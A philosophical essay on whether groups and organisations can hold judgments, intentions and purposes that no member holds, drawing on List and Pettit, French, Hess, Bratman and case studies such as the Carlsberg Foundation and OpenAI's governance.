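A group that uses the premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because it follows the majority on the premises and ignores what members think about the conclusion. The procedure suits bodies that must justify what they do, such as promotions committees and the trustees of a charity, because the group can point to a majority for each of its reasons. But the premises must be logically independent, or the votes on them could conflict. The members must also agree beforehand on which propositions are the premises. An employee who is certain that the sacrifice would be a mistake may start from that belief and infer that one of the three conditions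 must be false. The logic of the case may not settle who has the right starting point.

If the employees use a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the sacrifice and reject it unanimously. They avoid contradicting themselves by forming no collective view about the danger, the guard or the loss of pay, so the company's judgments are incomplete. This makes it hard to explain why the company turned the proposal down, because a majority would reject each possible reason. Only A thinks the guard is ineffective, only B thinks the danger is slight and only C thinks the loss is unbearable. A court that decided the contract case this way would also struggle to write a single opinion explaining its verdict.

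A sequential procedure settles the questions one at a time and treats earlier decisions as binding, as the political party might do. This keeps the group consistent, but the outcome depends on the order of the questions. If the employees vote on the danger, then the guard, then the loss, their answers commit them to the sacrifice before they vote on it. If they vote on the sacrifice first, they reject it. Once they also agree that the danger is serious and the guard effective, they must hold that the loss is unbearable, although two of the three think it is bearable. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore decide the result without changing anyone's mind.

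Pettit suggests a more flexible procedure, which he calls a straw vote. It has five steps:

1. The members vote on each issue as it arises.
2. They check whether the result is consistent with their earlier results.
3. If it is consistent, they adopt it, at least provisionally.
4. If it is inconsistent, they identify the smallest set of results that conflict.
5. They resolve the conflict by rejecting one or more of those results.

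This makes the order of voting less important, because the members may go back and reject an earlier result. But the votes no longer determine the group's judgments, since two companies whose employees voted the same way could discuss the conflict and reach different conclusions. A company's judgments will match those of one employee on all four questions if the members give up one of the three premises, but will match no employee's on all four if they keep the premises and accept the sacrifice.

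The procedure may also fail if nobody will give way, and Pettit accepts that the members may then have to dissolve the group. He mentions variations in which a committee does the checking or even chooses what to revise. The committee could also list the consistent combinations of judgments and let the members choose between them. There are four such combinations for *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*". But if the three voters each chose their own combination, they would tie and still have to negotiate.

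Some other ways of avoiding the dilemma also stop a group from holding a view that no member holds. The simplest is to let one person decide everything, which gives up anonymity. List and Pettit think company directors have a milder version of this authority, since shareholders can revolt. Another way is to rely on members being like-minded, which gives up universal domain. Suppose the members can line up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end and those who say no are all at the other. If there is an odd number of members, the one in the middle is always in the majority. The group's judgments are then the same as hers, and they are consistent because hers are.

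A group can also require more than a bare majority. If there are *k* questions, the group is guaranteed not to contradict itself if it accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. The judges face three questions, so each answer would need the support of more than two-thirds of them, which means all three. In the contract case, they would not all agree on any answer. List and Pettit say a group that required this much agreement would usually be in a state of "suspended animation". They are even less interested in letting a group accept contradictions, since it could hardly use contradictory judgments to decide what to do.

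### From a judgment to a purpose

The employees' vote supports the middle reading of the claim that an organisation can have a purpose that no member holds. On that reading, every member would reject the purpose if asked, and the organisation must also be an agent that pursues it. The premise-based procedure shows how the first condition could hold without anyone making a mistake. The second depends on whether the company acts on the resolution, for example by cancelling the pay rise, ordering the guard and looking for a different supplier when the first one lets it down. A resolution that nobody acts on is not a purpose of the company, just as the average of two people's forecasts is not a belief they hold.

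The company can act on the decision only if its members are willing to carry it out. A can think the guard is a waste of money and still order it, because she accepts that the company decides such matters by voting on the reasons. Her acceptance may be reluctant and may depend on getting her way on other occasions. If all three insisted on reversing the decision, the procedure could not make them carry it out. Pettit himself says that the members ultimately remain in charge.

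The case does not support the strong reading, because the employees' views on the premises and their acceptance of the procedure fully explain the decision. Pettit goes further and concludes that groups that reason this way have minds of their own, but the voting results do not establish this on their own.

### Do real groups meet the conditions?

In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) doubt that the theorem has much to do with how groups actually decide. They read List and Pettit as using it to argue that many group agents cannot be explained in terms of individuals. They object that the theorem's conditions do not describe real groups and, apart from the requirement that group judgments be rational, are not good general standards for them. Their evidence is a case study of the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules for company accounts apply in over a hundred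 countries. The study draws on interviews conducted between 2009 and 2016 with 21 people, most of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor. The rest included staff of other standard-setters and professional bodies.

Alexander and Morley found that the board's membership ruled out many combinations of opinion from the start. Two men picked the first fourteen members, including one of themselves, and a former member recalled that most of those they appointed thought alike. The board later split over whether companies should report assets and liabilities at current market value. Opponents called the supporters "space cadets", and the supporters called them "dinosaurs". Alexander and Morley count both the selection and the split as failures of universal domain. Both would also tend to make the discursive dilemma rarer. If everyone in each camp agreed about everything, for example, the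 majority's judgments would be those of the larger camp.

Anonymity failed as well. Supporters of market value dominated discussions, partly through force of personality and partly because many of their opponents were not native English speakers. Some members also wrote text for the technical staff, who were supposed to draft the standards independently. Alexander and Morley add that a company's directors should often give more weight to the finance director on some questions and the marketing director on others.

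The board tried hard to be consistent and had an official framework of definitions for that purpose. Yet it withdrew a proposed standard whose definition of "liability" conflicted with the framework, but kept another standard with a very similar definition in force. Alexander and Morley agree that groups should aim for consistency, but they think it can be wise to leave some questions undecided. They suggest that this is familiar from departmental meetings, where people put off hard decisions in the hope that they will go away.

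Systematicity is the condition that matters most to the argument. In 1995 the board's predecessor, a committee, was at risk of losing its authority. It needed the endorsement of the international body of stock exchange regulators, and to get it had to produce a set of core standards, including one on financial instruments, within three years. To save time, the committee copied much of an American standard and approved the text with very little discussion of the details. Members voted for what they thought would satisfy the regulators, so nobody could work out the committee's position on each accounting question from the members' own views on it.

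List and Pettit could accept much of this evidence. Their theorem implies that any group with consistent and complete judgments must break one of the other conditions, so we should expect to find groups that do. The stronger objection is that a group can break systematicity and still be easy to explain in terms of its members. The 1995 vote makes sense once we know what the members feared. Alexander and Morley allow that it may be hard to predict what a group will do from facts about its members, but they think we can often explain it afterwards. They conclude that those who believe in irreducible group agents must now show that there are some. Pettit's 2023 article, which sets out the straw vote, is not a reply to them.

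Their objection does not affect the pay-sacrifice case, which needs only one possible pattern of votes and a group that sticks to its procedure. The 1995 vote also suggests that a group may not need a voting paradox to adopt a view that no member holds. The committee's members may have had strong opinions about how companies should account for financial instruments, but they shared a reason to approve the American rules as a package, and that reason would have been enough even if none of them agreed with every rule.

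## How do an organisation's structure and rules give it purposes of its own?

The members of the 1995 committee could approve an accounting standard only because rules already set out who sat on it, how they voted and what followed from the vote. Without those rules, the same people raising their hands would only have been expressing opinions. A large organisation does most things without a vote. A buyer picks a supplier and an engineer approves a design, each within limits that somebody else set, perhaps years ago. Several philosophers have therefore looked for an organisation's purposes in its structure rather than in its votes.

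### French's internal decision structure

In *Corporate Moral Agency*, Peter French argues that corporations are moral persons. He thinks we can hold someone accountable for an event only if they intended it, or if it resulted directly from something they did intentionally. A corporation can therefore be accountable only if it has intentions that are not just those of some identifiable person or group inside it. French looks for these in the corporation's internal decision structure, his term for the chart of roles and the rules that turn members' acts into acts of the corporation. To see whether a decision belongs to the corporation, we have to check three things:

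1. The chart shows who holds which position and who reports to whom, so we can tell in what capacity a person acted.
2. Procedural rules determine how people in those positions decide for the corporation, for example by a majority vote of a committee.
3. The decision has to carry out an established corporate policy. By this French means the general aims and beliefs that guide the business, which may differ from its public image.

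French compares the chart to the chess pieces and the rules to the moves each piece may make. A game of chess is more than what any one piece does, because moves make up a game only when they are combined under the rules.

French's example is the Gulf Oil Corporation, where three executives have to decide whether the company will join an international uranium cartel. They have many reports from lower down the company, including forecasts, legal opinions and departmental recommendations. So many people have worked on these reports that any one author's private motives no longer count for much. The executives vote to join. Because Gulf's rules let these three settle the matter by vote, French says we can describe the same event both as "the executives voted in favour" and as "Gulf decided to join the cartel".

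French borrows the idea of redescription from the philosopher Donald Davidson. When Hamlet stabs the man behind the curtain, he kills Polonius. This is one act under two descriptions, and Hamlet intended it only under the first. In the Gulf case, however, the second description names a different agent. Davidson's idea does not by itself justify that change, so French relies on the rules to justify it.

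An organisation's intention comes from its established policy. Suppose that joining the cartel carries out Gulf's policy of protecting its mining business. French would then say that Gulf joined because it wanted to protect that business and believed that joining would do so. One executive may have voted yes to please his boss, and another so that the meeting would end in time for lunch. These motives explain the executives' votes, but they are not Gulf's reason for joining.

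The real Gulf did take part in a uranium cartel in the 1970s, through a Canadian subsidiary. According to *Energy*, Time's report on the affair, Gulf maintained that it had joined under an implied threat of being driven out of Canada, where it had a large mining operation. One can test this claim about the company's reason against its letters and memorandums without knowing what any executive privately wanted. To this extent, French describes an ordinary way of attributing reasons to companies, and courts have their own versions of it.

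But the practice does not show that Gulf has a mind. When a registrar signs a marriage certificate, the rules let us redescribe the signature as the state's recognition of the marriage, and someone who thinks the state is a fiction can accept this. French still needs a reason to think that the rules create an agent with intentions, rather than just a convenient way of describing what officials do.

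### Decisions that do not follow the chart

Danley's *Corporate Moral Agency: The Case for Anthropological Bigotry* replies to French with a dilemma. The official structure doesn't reflect how people in companies make decisions. For example, the finance director might settle a question over a game of golf, and the committee might approve it a week later without discussion. French could revise the structure to include such informal decisions. But if it simply recorded how people decide, it would no longer be a standard for telling which acts are the corporation's.

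John Danley adds that if the structure includes the corporate charter, a corporation could never act illegally. Charters usually authorise companies to pursue only lawful business. If directors vote to fix prices, they have gone beyond the charter, so on French's test the price-fixing would be theirs and not the company's. French could avoid this absurd result by disregarding the charter and counting only the rules that people in the company actually follow, but he would then have to explain why an informal practice has the authority to turn a person's act into the company's.

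Danley also accuses French of changing the meaning of "intend". He says plants and chess computers might also intend things in the sense that a company does. A functionalist can accept this about the chess computer, since the table-top robot already counts as an agent on List and Pettit's minimal account. Danley prefers to compare a corporation to a machine that people design, modify and operate, often for the benefit of a few, and he thinks we should be concerned with the designers and operators.

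Kendy Hess accepts that the official chart is a poor guide to a company's structure, and counts unwritten practice as part of that structure. In *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, Hess (2014) describes three processes by which a company can acquire a commitment. The first is explicit, as when a board votes. The second is distributed among people who each settle part of a question. For example, the chemists at Acme, Hess's fictional manufacturer, might choose a new solvent, the buyers might sign a ten-year contract for it, and the lawyers might obtain a permit to use it at one site. Together they would have committed Acme to making a certain product in a certain place for a decade, although perhaps nobody considered whether it should. Hess argues that companies depend on such decisions because specialists rarely have time to meet, and that neither French's account nor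 List and Pettit's allows for them.

The third process is cultural. If Acme's new methods damage the environment, the costs may build up in records that nobody has read as a whole. Members may respond piecemeal to complaints, fines or the price of waste disposal, and over time the company may return to good habits. Hess allows that this could happen without any member intending or noticing it.

On this account, members act on a corporate commitment if they would not have acted as they did without it, even if they do not know about it. This deals well with the golf course example, but it seems too broad. A clerk who steals from Acme by submitting false invoices, each small enough to escape checking, would not have done so if Acme had not been committed to paying small invoices promptly. Yet the theft is hardly something Acme did. Hess therefore needs a further condition that links the act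 to the company's goals.

### The rational point of view

Hess gets that link from Carol Rovane's idea of a rational point of view, introduced in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998). It consists of the beliefs and aims that someone weighs together and tries to make consistent when deliberating about what to do. Rovane thinks such a point of view need not belong to exactly one human being, and that several people can deliberate from the same one. When they do, part of each person's thinking belongs to the group, and the point of view each has left is, in her view, smaller than a whole human being's.

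Rovane does not think voting is a good way to create a group agent. People who vote the same way today often have different reasons, so they may split tomorrow, and the results are unlikely to look like one agent's reasoning. She wants the members to reason together from shared considerations. She does not offer this as a realistic picture of very large groups, and she thinks the less a group reasons this way, the weaker the grounds for calling it an agent.

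Hess's account of organisational purposes is less demanding. *Corporate Crocodile Tears* (Björnsson and Hess 2017) describes a company called Acme that is committed to claims, such as that new products are a good way to increase profit, and to goals, such as being profitable and environmentally responsible. Acme therefore plans a new product line that will do little environmental harm. We would expect it to qualify its environmental goal if the cleaner version turns out to be ruinously expensive, or to give that goal more weight if customers love the product, and to advertise the fact that they do.

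Björnsson and Hess draw three conclusions from this. Acme's commitments guide its behaviour in the way that beliefs, desires and intentions guide ours. They fit together reasonably well and include views about Acme's abilities and its relations with others, so they amount to a rational point of view. Finally, the commitments belong to Acme and not to its members. Employees may agree or disagree with them, and many have probably never thought about them.

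Acme's commitments guide even people who do not share them, because they are built into budgets, job descriptions, bonuses and habits. A chemist who thinks the environmental policy is a waste of money still stores the solvent correctly, because her manager will check. A director who thinks the world has enough industrial chemicals can still vote for a new one, because her job is to decide what follows from Acme's commitments, not to say what she would like. Each director can therefore vote against her own opinion on every point, unlike the employees in the pay-sacrifice vote, who gave their honest opinions on each premise and let the rule determine the result.

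Acme's commitments can also outlast the people who made them. A new employee finds the forms, the contracts and colleagues' expectations already in place, and soon passes them on to someone newer. Hess points out that even a new chief executive normally has to work with the existing commitments and change things gradually. In Hess's view, a belief imposed on Acme in violation of its other commitments would not be Acme's own, much as a belief from brainwashing or hypnosis might not really be a person's own.

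Persistence through turnover does not show that something is an agent, since a language can outlast generations of speakers and has no goals. Realists need a goal that not only persists but also leads new people to respond to new circumstances in ways that serve it. A deflationary account can also allow for turnover. Kirk Ludwig, for instance, proposes reading statements about Acme as statements about whoever fills its roles at the time.

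Realists also have to say whose behaviour they mean. Hess counts as members those whose actions regularly shape the company's point of view and are shaped by it. This includes most employees, but a contractor who has worked at Acme for years may also qualify, since formal titles and payment don't decide membership. Some cases will have no clear answer. This isn't a serious problem for a functionalist, because it can also be unclear where an animal's body ends, but it makes it harder to say exactly who has to do what for Acme to intend something.

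According to Hess, corporate commitments depend on what members do, whatever they prefer. This rules out Quinton's kind of shorthand, but not every deflationary account. The chemist who stores the solvent correctly intends to follow the policy, even though she dislikes it, and her manager intends to check. A long enough list of these intentions, and the habits that go with them, might describe everything Acme does without ascribing a goal to it. Hess's best reply is that such a list would be unmanageably long and would have to change every time someone left, whereas we could keep using the same statement about Acme's goal to predict what Acme does. On an interpretivist view of the mind, that is a good reason to accept the statement as literally true.

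### Institutional intentions without a unified mind

Bratman's account of small groups requires every participant to intend the joint action, but he drops this requirement for institutions. In *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), he begins with social rules, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A central group, which Bratman calls the kernel, shares a policy of following a rule. People in the surrounding penumbra follow the rule for their own reasons. A cashier may follow a bank's rules only because she wants to be paid.

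Some of these rules are rules of procedure, which set out how to reach a decision and what people in various roles should then do. Suppose the bank's planning committee follows its procedure and decides to open a branch in Leeds. Staff then look for premises, recruit a manager, and reject plans that would use up the money. The decision works much as an individual's intention does in Bratman's theory, and he counts it as the bank's intention. Bratman's *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions* describes institutional intentions as the outputs of such procedures. These intentions require neither a matching shared intention nor "a dense, holistic institutional subject".

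On a common view about minds, which Davidson did much to promote, nobody can have just one intention. To intend to open a branch in Leeds, you need many related beliefs and desires about towns, customers and money, and these have to cohere. Bratman denies that an institution needs such a set of attitudes to have an intention. In a review of *Shared and Institutional Agency*, Roth (2023) describes institutional intention, as Bratman understands it, as a form of intention "decoupled from reasons".

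The uranium cartel illustrates this. Time describes its procedure for orders from countries outside its list of exceptions. A member that learned of a possible order had to tell the secretariat. The cartel then picked one company to bid at a price it had set and another to submit a higher, losing bid. It also punished members who broke ranks, once ordering Gulf's subsidiary to buy 300 tons of uranium from an Australian company whose deal the subsidiary had tried to step into. If these procedures rested on social rules of the right kind, Bratman could say that the cartel intended a certain company to win a certain order. The company that submitted the losing bid would probably rather have won the order. Bratman's claim wouldn't require the cartel to have a rich view of the world, or even a settled opinion about nuclear power.

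List and Pettit expect more of a group agent. It needs consistent judgments on connected questions, which is why the discursive dilemma matters so much to them. If the employees in the pay-sacrifice case vote only on the conclusion, the company rejects the sacrifice without a collective view of the reasons. On Bratman's account, it can still intend to go ahead with the pay rise. On List and Pettit's account, a company that usually decided like this would be a poor candidate for agency, because it would have little basis for deciding what to do when circumstances changed.

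Bratman's weaker requirement is easier for real institutions to meet. Members of a committee often agree on what to do only because they stop arguing about why, as the accounting committee seems to have done in 1995. But the weaker requirement means Bratman can say less about what an institution believes and why it acts. If a carmaker recalls a model, we may want to know whether it did so because it believed the brakes were faulty or because a regulator was about to force it. If the company's procedure settled only whether to recall the model, there may be no answer. French and Hess can at least look for one in the company's policies and other commitments.

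Bratman regards institutions as genuine agents, although he constructs them from the plans of individuals. One can therefore accept that a bank literally intends to open a branch and that facts about people and their plans make this true. It is harder for an individualist to say whether the bank's own purpose explains anything that those facts don't, and the answer may vary between organisations.

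### The Tennessee Valley Authority and the March of Dimes

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied an organisation with commitments that nobody had chosen. The United States Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to control floods, produce electricity and improve farming in a poor region. Its directors wanted to work through local institutions, so they handed much of the farm programme to the state agricultural colleges. The colleges had close ties to the better-off farmers, who became valuable political allies of the Authority. Selznick argued that this support constrained the Authority, which ended up opposing other federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers and conserve soil, and abandoning a policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

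French would have trouble classifying these commitments, because they grew out of arrangements that the directors had approved but conflicted with some of the Authority's declared aims. Hess can accommodate them more easily, because she allows commitments to develop through habit and piecemeal decisions. But it is doubtful that they were purposes, since many of the commitments Selznick described were constraints. Someone with a large mortgage, for example, has to take it into account when she makes decisions, but paying the bank is not her aim in life.

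Congress could have rewritten the Authority's purposes, and the directors could have ended the agreements with the colleges, though they would have lost allies they needed. An individualist can explain all this at least as well as a realist can. The Authority's agricultural staff largely shared the colleges' outlook and acted on it, while other officials put up with the results to protect the electricity programme. Nobody chose the overall pattern, but individual choices can produce a pattern that nobody chose, as they do in a traffic jam.

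The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which later took the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes, outlived its original purpose. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and it funded the research behind the Salk vaccine, which a large trial showed to be effective in 1955. In *The Volunteers* (1957), David Sills thought the Foundation had built a national network of volunteers whose attachment went beyond polio, and that it could find a new goal, as other voluntary organisations had done. In 1958 it announced that it would turn to other conditions, including birth defects.

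A realist can say that the Foundation acted as a sensible person would after finishing a piece of work, by using its skills and contacts for something else. The change is harder to explain on French's theory, which says that a corporate decision must carry out an established policy, because the Foundation's established policy was to fight polio. Saying that it had always had a broader policy of protecting children's health doesn't explain the choice if we infer that policy only after seeing what the Foundation chose.

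The national leaders had the power to change the goal, though they could not have done much without the volunteers. Basil O'Connor, who had led the Foundation from the beginning, was still in charge in 1958. He wanted it to carry on, its employees presumably wanted to keep their jobs, and many volunteers were proud of what they had done together. These facts are enough to explain the change. The case shows that an organisation can survive the loss of its central purpose. But it fits an individualist account as well as a realist one, and perhaps better, because the same man led the Foundation before and after the change.

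### Foundations without owners

The opposite happened at the Carlsberg Foundation, which has kept its main purpose although all its original members are dead. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen, who died in 1887, set it up in Copenhagen in 1876 to support science, and later left it his brewery. It still controls the Carlsberg company and pays for research.

Denmark has many foundations like this, including the one that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. They have no shareholders and no members who could sell them or share out their assets. The founder gives up the property permanently, and a board runs the foundation under a charter that states its purpose. To change that purpose, the board usually needs the consent of public authorities, who will want to know why the foundation can't sensibly carry on with the old one.

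Of the four cases, this one gives realists the most support. The foundation has a purpose but no owners, so its purpose cannot be shorthand for what owners want. Nor can it be what the founder wants, since he is dead. The trustees need not share it as individuals. One of them might think hospitals need the money far more than physicists do and still vote every year to fund physics. Foundations also do more than repeat what their founders did. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed with the board of Novo Nordisk about how much of that board to replace. The company's chair and six other directors stepped down, and the Foundation's own chair took over. A realist can see this as an agent adjusting its means, using its votes to protect a company its purpose depends on.

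But identifiable people pushed for the changes at Novo Nordisk, and they presumably thought the changes were a good idea. An individualist can also explain why the Carlsberg Foundation has supported science for so long without attributing any attitudes to it. Jacobsen wrote down what he wanted, Danish law makes his instructions hard to change, and each generation of trustees has accepted the duty to carry them out. People follow wills in much the same way without supposing that a will is an agent.

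The individualist explanation works best when the charter gives clear instructions. It is less complete when the trustees must decide something Jacobsen never considered, such as how much of the brewery the foundation should give up so that the brewery can buy a foreign rival. They then have to reason from the foundation's purposes, past decisions and view of the market, and each can do this without sharing its priorities. That is very close to what Björnsson and Hess describe at Acme. The case supports the weak reading of the claim that an organisation can have a purpose no member holds, but not the middle one, since it gives no reason to think that the trustees would all reject the purpose if asked.

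### OpenAI's mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as an American non-profit to develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay limited profits to investors and was controlled by the non-profit's board. The board had a legal duty to the mission, not to the investors, so on paper this was a clear case of an organisation's structure giving it a purpose.

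In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The directors had followed the chart of roles, but the power lay partly with people below them on the chart. The case supports Danley's argument well. Hess would look past the chart to the commitments that guided people's work, but these are hard to identify. Some employees may have believed that Altman's return was best for the mission, while others may have been thinking about the value of their shares, and we can't infer their motives from the outcome.

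At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. When the restructuring was completed that October, the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Both bodies have the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

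A realist might say that the mission survived a new legal form, new investors and an almost entirely new board. It may even have limited what the leaders could do, since without a charitable purpose the attorneys general would have had much less to enforce. But an individualist can say that these limits came from officials with legal powers, and that the mission mattered because those officials cared about it. Formally, the Foundation's directors can try to change the purpose, subject to charity law and the attorneys general. Employees and investors also affect what the purpose means in practice, because the directors need their cooperation.

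Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. OpenAI denied this and completed the restructuring while the case was pending. The two sides disagreed partly about what the purpose had been. OpenAI has plainly changed its purpose if it was to do open research without seeking profit, but if it was to make sure that a very powerful technology benefits everyone, raising billions from investors could be a means to that end.

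A purpose as broad as the second is compatible with almost anything OpenAI might do, so it does little to explain what OpenAI does. An interpretivist should therefore be slow to ascribe it to the organisation because of a mission statement alone. Better evidence would be a pattern of costly decisions that make sense only in light of the mission, such as turning down profitable business when neither regulators nor customers had asked OpenAI to. By contrast, much of the evidence about the original purpose came from emails between the founders, which show what a few people wanted and told one another in the early years.

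## How can an organisation commit itself through those who speak for it?

A mission statement on its own is weak evidence of what an organisation is trying to do. But organisations also make narrower statements, such as promises to a customer or a regulator, and people rely on them. Pettit thinks that such a statement can give the organisation the intention it describes, and not just provide evidence of it, if the right person or procedure issues the statement and the members go along with it. He begins with the members, because words spoken in a company's name would change nothing if nobody acted on them.

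### Acquiescence

A flock of birds can forage like a single agent without any bird knowing it. Each bird may simply fly towards food it detects while staying within a certain distance of its neighbours. Pettit doubts that people could form a group agent in this way. We treat whatever someone does for a company, even under pressure, as her own action, and we can ask her to justify or excuse it.

He concludes that human group agents depend on their members' acquiescence. A member acquiesces by playing the part the organisation requires of her and accepting that others may play theirs. For example, a machinist follows the production schedule and accepts that the finance director decides whether the company borrows money.

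Acquiescence must be intentional, though only in a weak sense. Pettit compares it to climbing in dangerous mountains, where the climber does not want to risk her health but knows that she is doing so. The machinist may want only her wages, but she must know that her work contributes to what the company does. She does not need to know every purpose her work serves, so this is compatible with Hess's claim that employees can serve a corporate commitment they have never heard of.

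Acquiescence need not be voluntary. In the stronger of Pettit's two senses, an action is voluntary only if the person had an acceptable alternative. Someone who will starve unless she takes a factory job has no such alternative. She may still take it willingly if the wages are good, or unwillingly if the employer exploits her situation. Either way she knows what she is taking part in, so she can help to constitute the group agent. Acquiescence is therefore much weaker than consent, and a company can have intentions even when most of its workers resent them.

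### The authorised voice

Members who are ready to go along with the group need a set of aims and views to follow. Pettit takes his first model from Thomas Hobbes, who imagined a company of merchants with a single spokesperson. She states the company's aims and its view of the world, revises them when circumstances change, and gives the members their tasks. She can direct everything herself, or leave routine business to standing rules and step in when something goes wrong.

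An authorised spokesperson's statements settle what the group thinks and intends, as long as the members go along with them. Suppose the spokesperson for a group of merchants announces that they will send two ships to Lisbon in the spring, although no such plan existed before she spoke. The members then start buying cargo and hiring sailors. Their readiness to act on her words makes the plan function as the group's intention.

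Pettit admits that one could describe this group as a powerful individual with many helpers. Townsend (2013) reports in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* that List and Pettit call Hobbes's theory a "redundant realism" because we could restate all its claims about the group as claims about individuals.

Hobbes also thought that members could follow a majority vote instead of one person. Pettit thinks that, because of the discursive dilemma, they must construct a voice, for instance through the straw vote. He thinks the choices this involves show that the group makes up its own mind, whereas a group that follows a dictator adopts a mind that already exists.

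Townsend asks who sets up the procedure, since a group without a voice cannot decide to create one. Pettit answers that the founders act jointly, much as the rescuers on the beach do, to adopt goals and rules for making later decisions. Townsend doubts that individuals can intend to become cogs in another agent's reasoning, and suggests that recognition by outsiders helps to create a group agent. The doubt seems overstated. Partners who sign a company's articles of association only have to intend to follow the rules, even if they don't foresee or approve of every decision the rules will produce.

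### From avowal to pledge

Someone who merely reports an intention can later excuse herself for not acting on it by saying that she misread her own mind or that she has since changed it. A speaker who avows an intention, in Pettit's sense of the word, gives up the first excuse, and one who pledges it gives up both.

Pettit's argument that groups can avow and pledge has five steps:

1. The authorised voice does not describe attitudes that the group already has. Given the members' acquiescence, its statements make it the case that the group has them.
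2. The voice was not relying on evidence about the group's mind, so such evidence cannot have misled it.
3. If the group fails to act as its voice said it would, it therefore cannot plead that it misread its own mind. Its statements about its attitudes are always avowals.
4. A group often gains when others can rely on it completely. The prospect of this gain, and of a reputation for keeping its word, may be enough to stop it from dropping an intention.
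5. When the prospect is enough, the group can safely give up the excuse of a changed mind as well, and so pledge the intention.

The first three steps have the odd consequence that a company cannot be wrong when it states what it wants, although a person can.

A group can pledge only intentions. A manufacturer can avow the belief that its kettles are safe, but it can't pledge to believe this next June, because beliefs have to follow the evidence, and tests may show by then that the kettles are dangerous. Pettit makes a similar point about desires, which depend on something being attractive in a particular respect. A company that wants to open a factory in a town because wages there are low can pledge to open it, but it can't pledge to keep wanting to, since wages may rise.

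Organisations can also commit themselves by saying nothing. In a society where everyone expects companies to respect property and keep their promises, a company that doesn't object invites others to rely on it to do both. Pettit calls these virtual commitments. Through them and its explicit commitments, a company presents an image of itself that others can rely on, and accepts that it must answer for failing to live up to that image. Hobbes called this "personating", and in his sense anything that can do it is a person. Pettit distinguishes this sense from the one in which being a person is a moral status. A company may be a Hobbesian person, able to make contracts and answer for breaking them, even if nothing we do to it could matter for the company's own sake.

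### A promise about a kettle

Suppose a customer tells the manufacturer that her kettle caught fire. The man who answers the phone says he thinks head office means to look into it. He is only reporting what he believes the company intends. If nothing happens, he can say that he misunderstood head office or that it has since changed its mind.

The director of customer relations, whom the board has authorised to deal with complaints, then writes that the company intends to investigate. On Pettit's account this is an avowal. If no investigation follows, the company cannot say that it was wrong about what it intended, though it could still say that it reconsidered after a more urgent problem came up.

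Finally, the chief executive promises that the company will investigate and send the customer its findings by June. The company has pledged its intention and given up that excuse too. It can still offer other excuses, such as that a flood destroyed the kettle before anyone could examine it.

In April the chief executive leaves. The promise remains, because she made it as the holder of an office that her successor now fills, and not only as an expression of her personal intention. Stoutland (2008) contrasts organisations with people who nail up a board together. Such a group ends when the job is done, whereas a company outlives its particular members and has established relations of authority. The new chief executive cannot escape the promise by telling the customer that he never intended to investigate, because nobody had claimed that he did.

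Whether the company still intends to investigate depends on what happened inside it. If an engineer already has the kettle on her bench, the intention has survived the change of chief executive. If nobody opened a file and the new chief executive has never heard of the promise, it is hard to see what would now count as the company's intention to investigate. Even then, the customer can complain if June passes without a letter, so the promise has survived even if the intention has not.

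### When conduct contradicts the voice

Some public statements have little effect on what a company does. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, declared that companies should serve workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Georgetown Law's *More than Lofty Promises* (2022) compared Unilever's record on climate and sustainability with those of three competitors that had signed the declaration (Clorox, Johnson & Johnson, and Procter & Gamble). It found no evidence that the three had taken tangible action on their wider stated purpose, partly, it said, because they reported so little that an outsider could not easily tell an empty pledge from an effective one. Fairfax (2025) cites a more direct conflict, in which an Amazon subsidiary cut health benefits for part-time workers shortly after a pledge to honour stakeholders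 was signed.

A single decision that goes against a company's announced intention doesn't prove that the company never had it. People who sincerely intend to exercise sometimes stay at home. But if managers ignore a mission statement year after year, and nobody expects them to do otherwise, it doesn't guide the company. Pettit can accept this, since he says that the voice settles the group's attitudes only when the members acquiesce. On his view, the voice isn't the only source of those attitudes either, because groups also act on some beliefs it has never expressed, which we ascribe to them to make sense of their behaviour.

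This reply weakens the second step of Pettit's argument. If words create an attitude only when members are disposed to act on them, a speaker can be wrong about whether members have that disposition. A chief executive might honestly announce that her company puts safety first, and then discover that its plant managers have been rewarding speed for years. She could truthfully say she had been mistaken about what kind of company it was, which is an excuse he says is unavailable.

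Pettit might answer that nobody would accept this excuse. According to Townsend's *Groups with minds of their own making*, Pettit wrote in an earlier paper that a spokesperson in this position can only resign, find a different excuse or apologise. This plausibly describes how we treat companies, but it means that a company's statement is an avowal because we hold the company to it, even though the company might have been mistaken. The original argument works better for the two ships, where the spokesperson assigns the tasks and can see whether anyone is doing them, than for a general value such as putting safety first.

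### Can a company speak in the first person?

When someone says "I intend to resign", she speaks with an authority that her colleagues lack when they say the same about her, and she commits herself in a way that they can't. In 2014 the philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid asked whether corporations can express their attitudes with this first-person authority. List and Pettit had claimed that some corporations are persons, but Schmid argued that corporations' ability to speak in this way is extremely limited. He allowed that when a member says what "we" think, her words normally carry something resembling part of the commitment that comes with "I".

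A press officer illustrates the difficulty, because she learns what her company intends by reading the board's minutes and could misread them. Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, discusses a statement that Barack Obama issued through a spokesman in 2017, denying that he had ordered surveillance of any American citizen. If the spokesman had got the message wrong, Obama could have corrected him, just as a board can correct a press officer. Pettit can reply that the authorised voice here is the board's resolution, not the press officer's announcement. But customers usually hear only the announcement, which is a report of the resolution.

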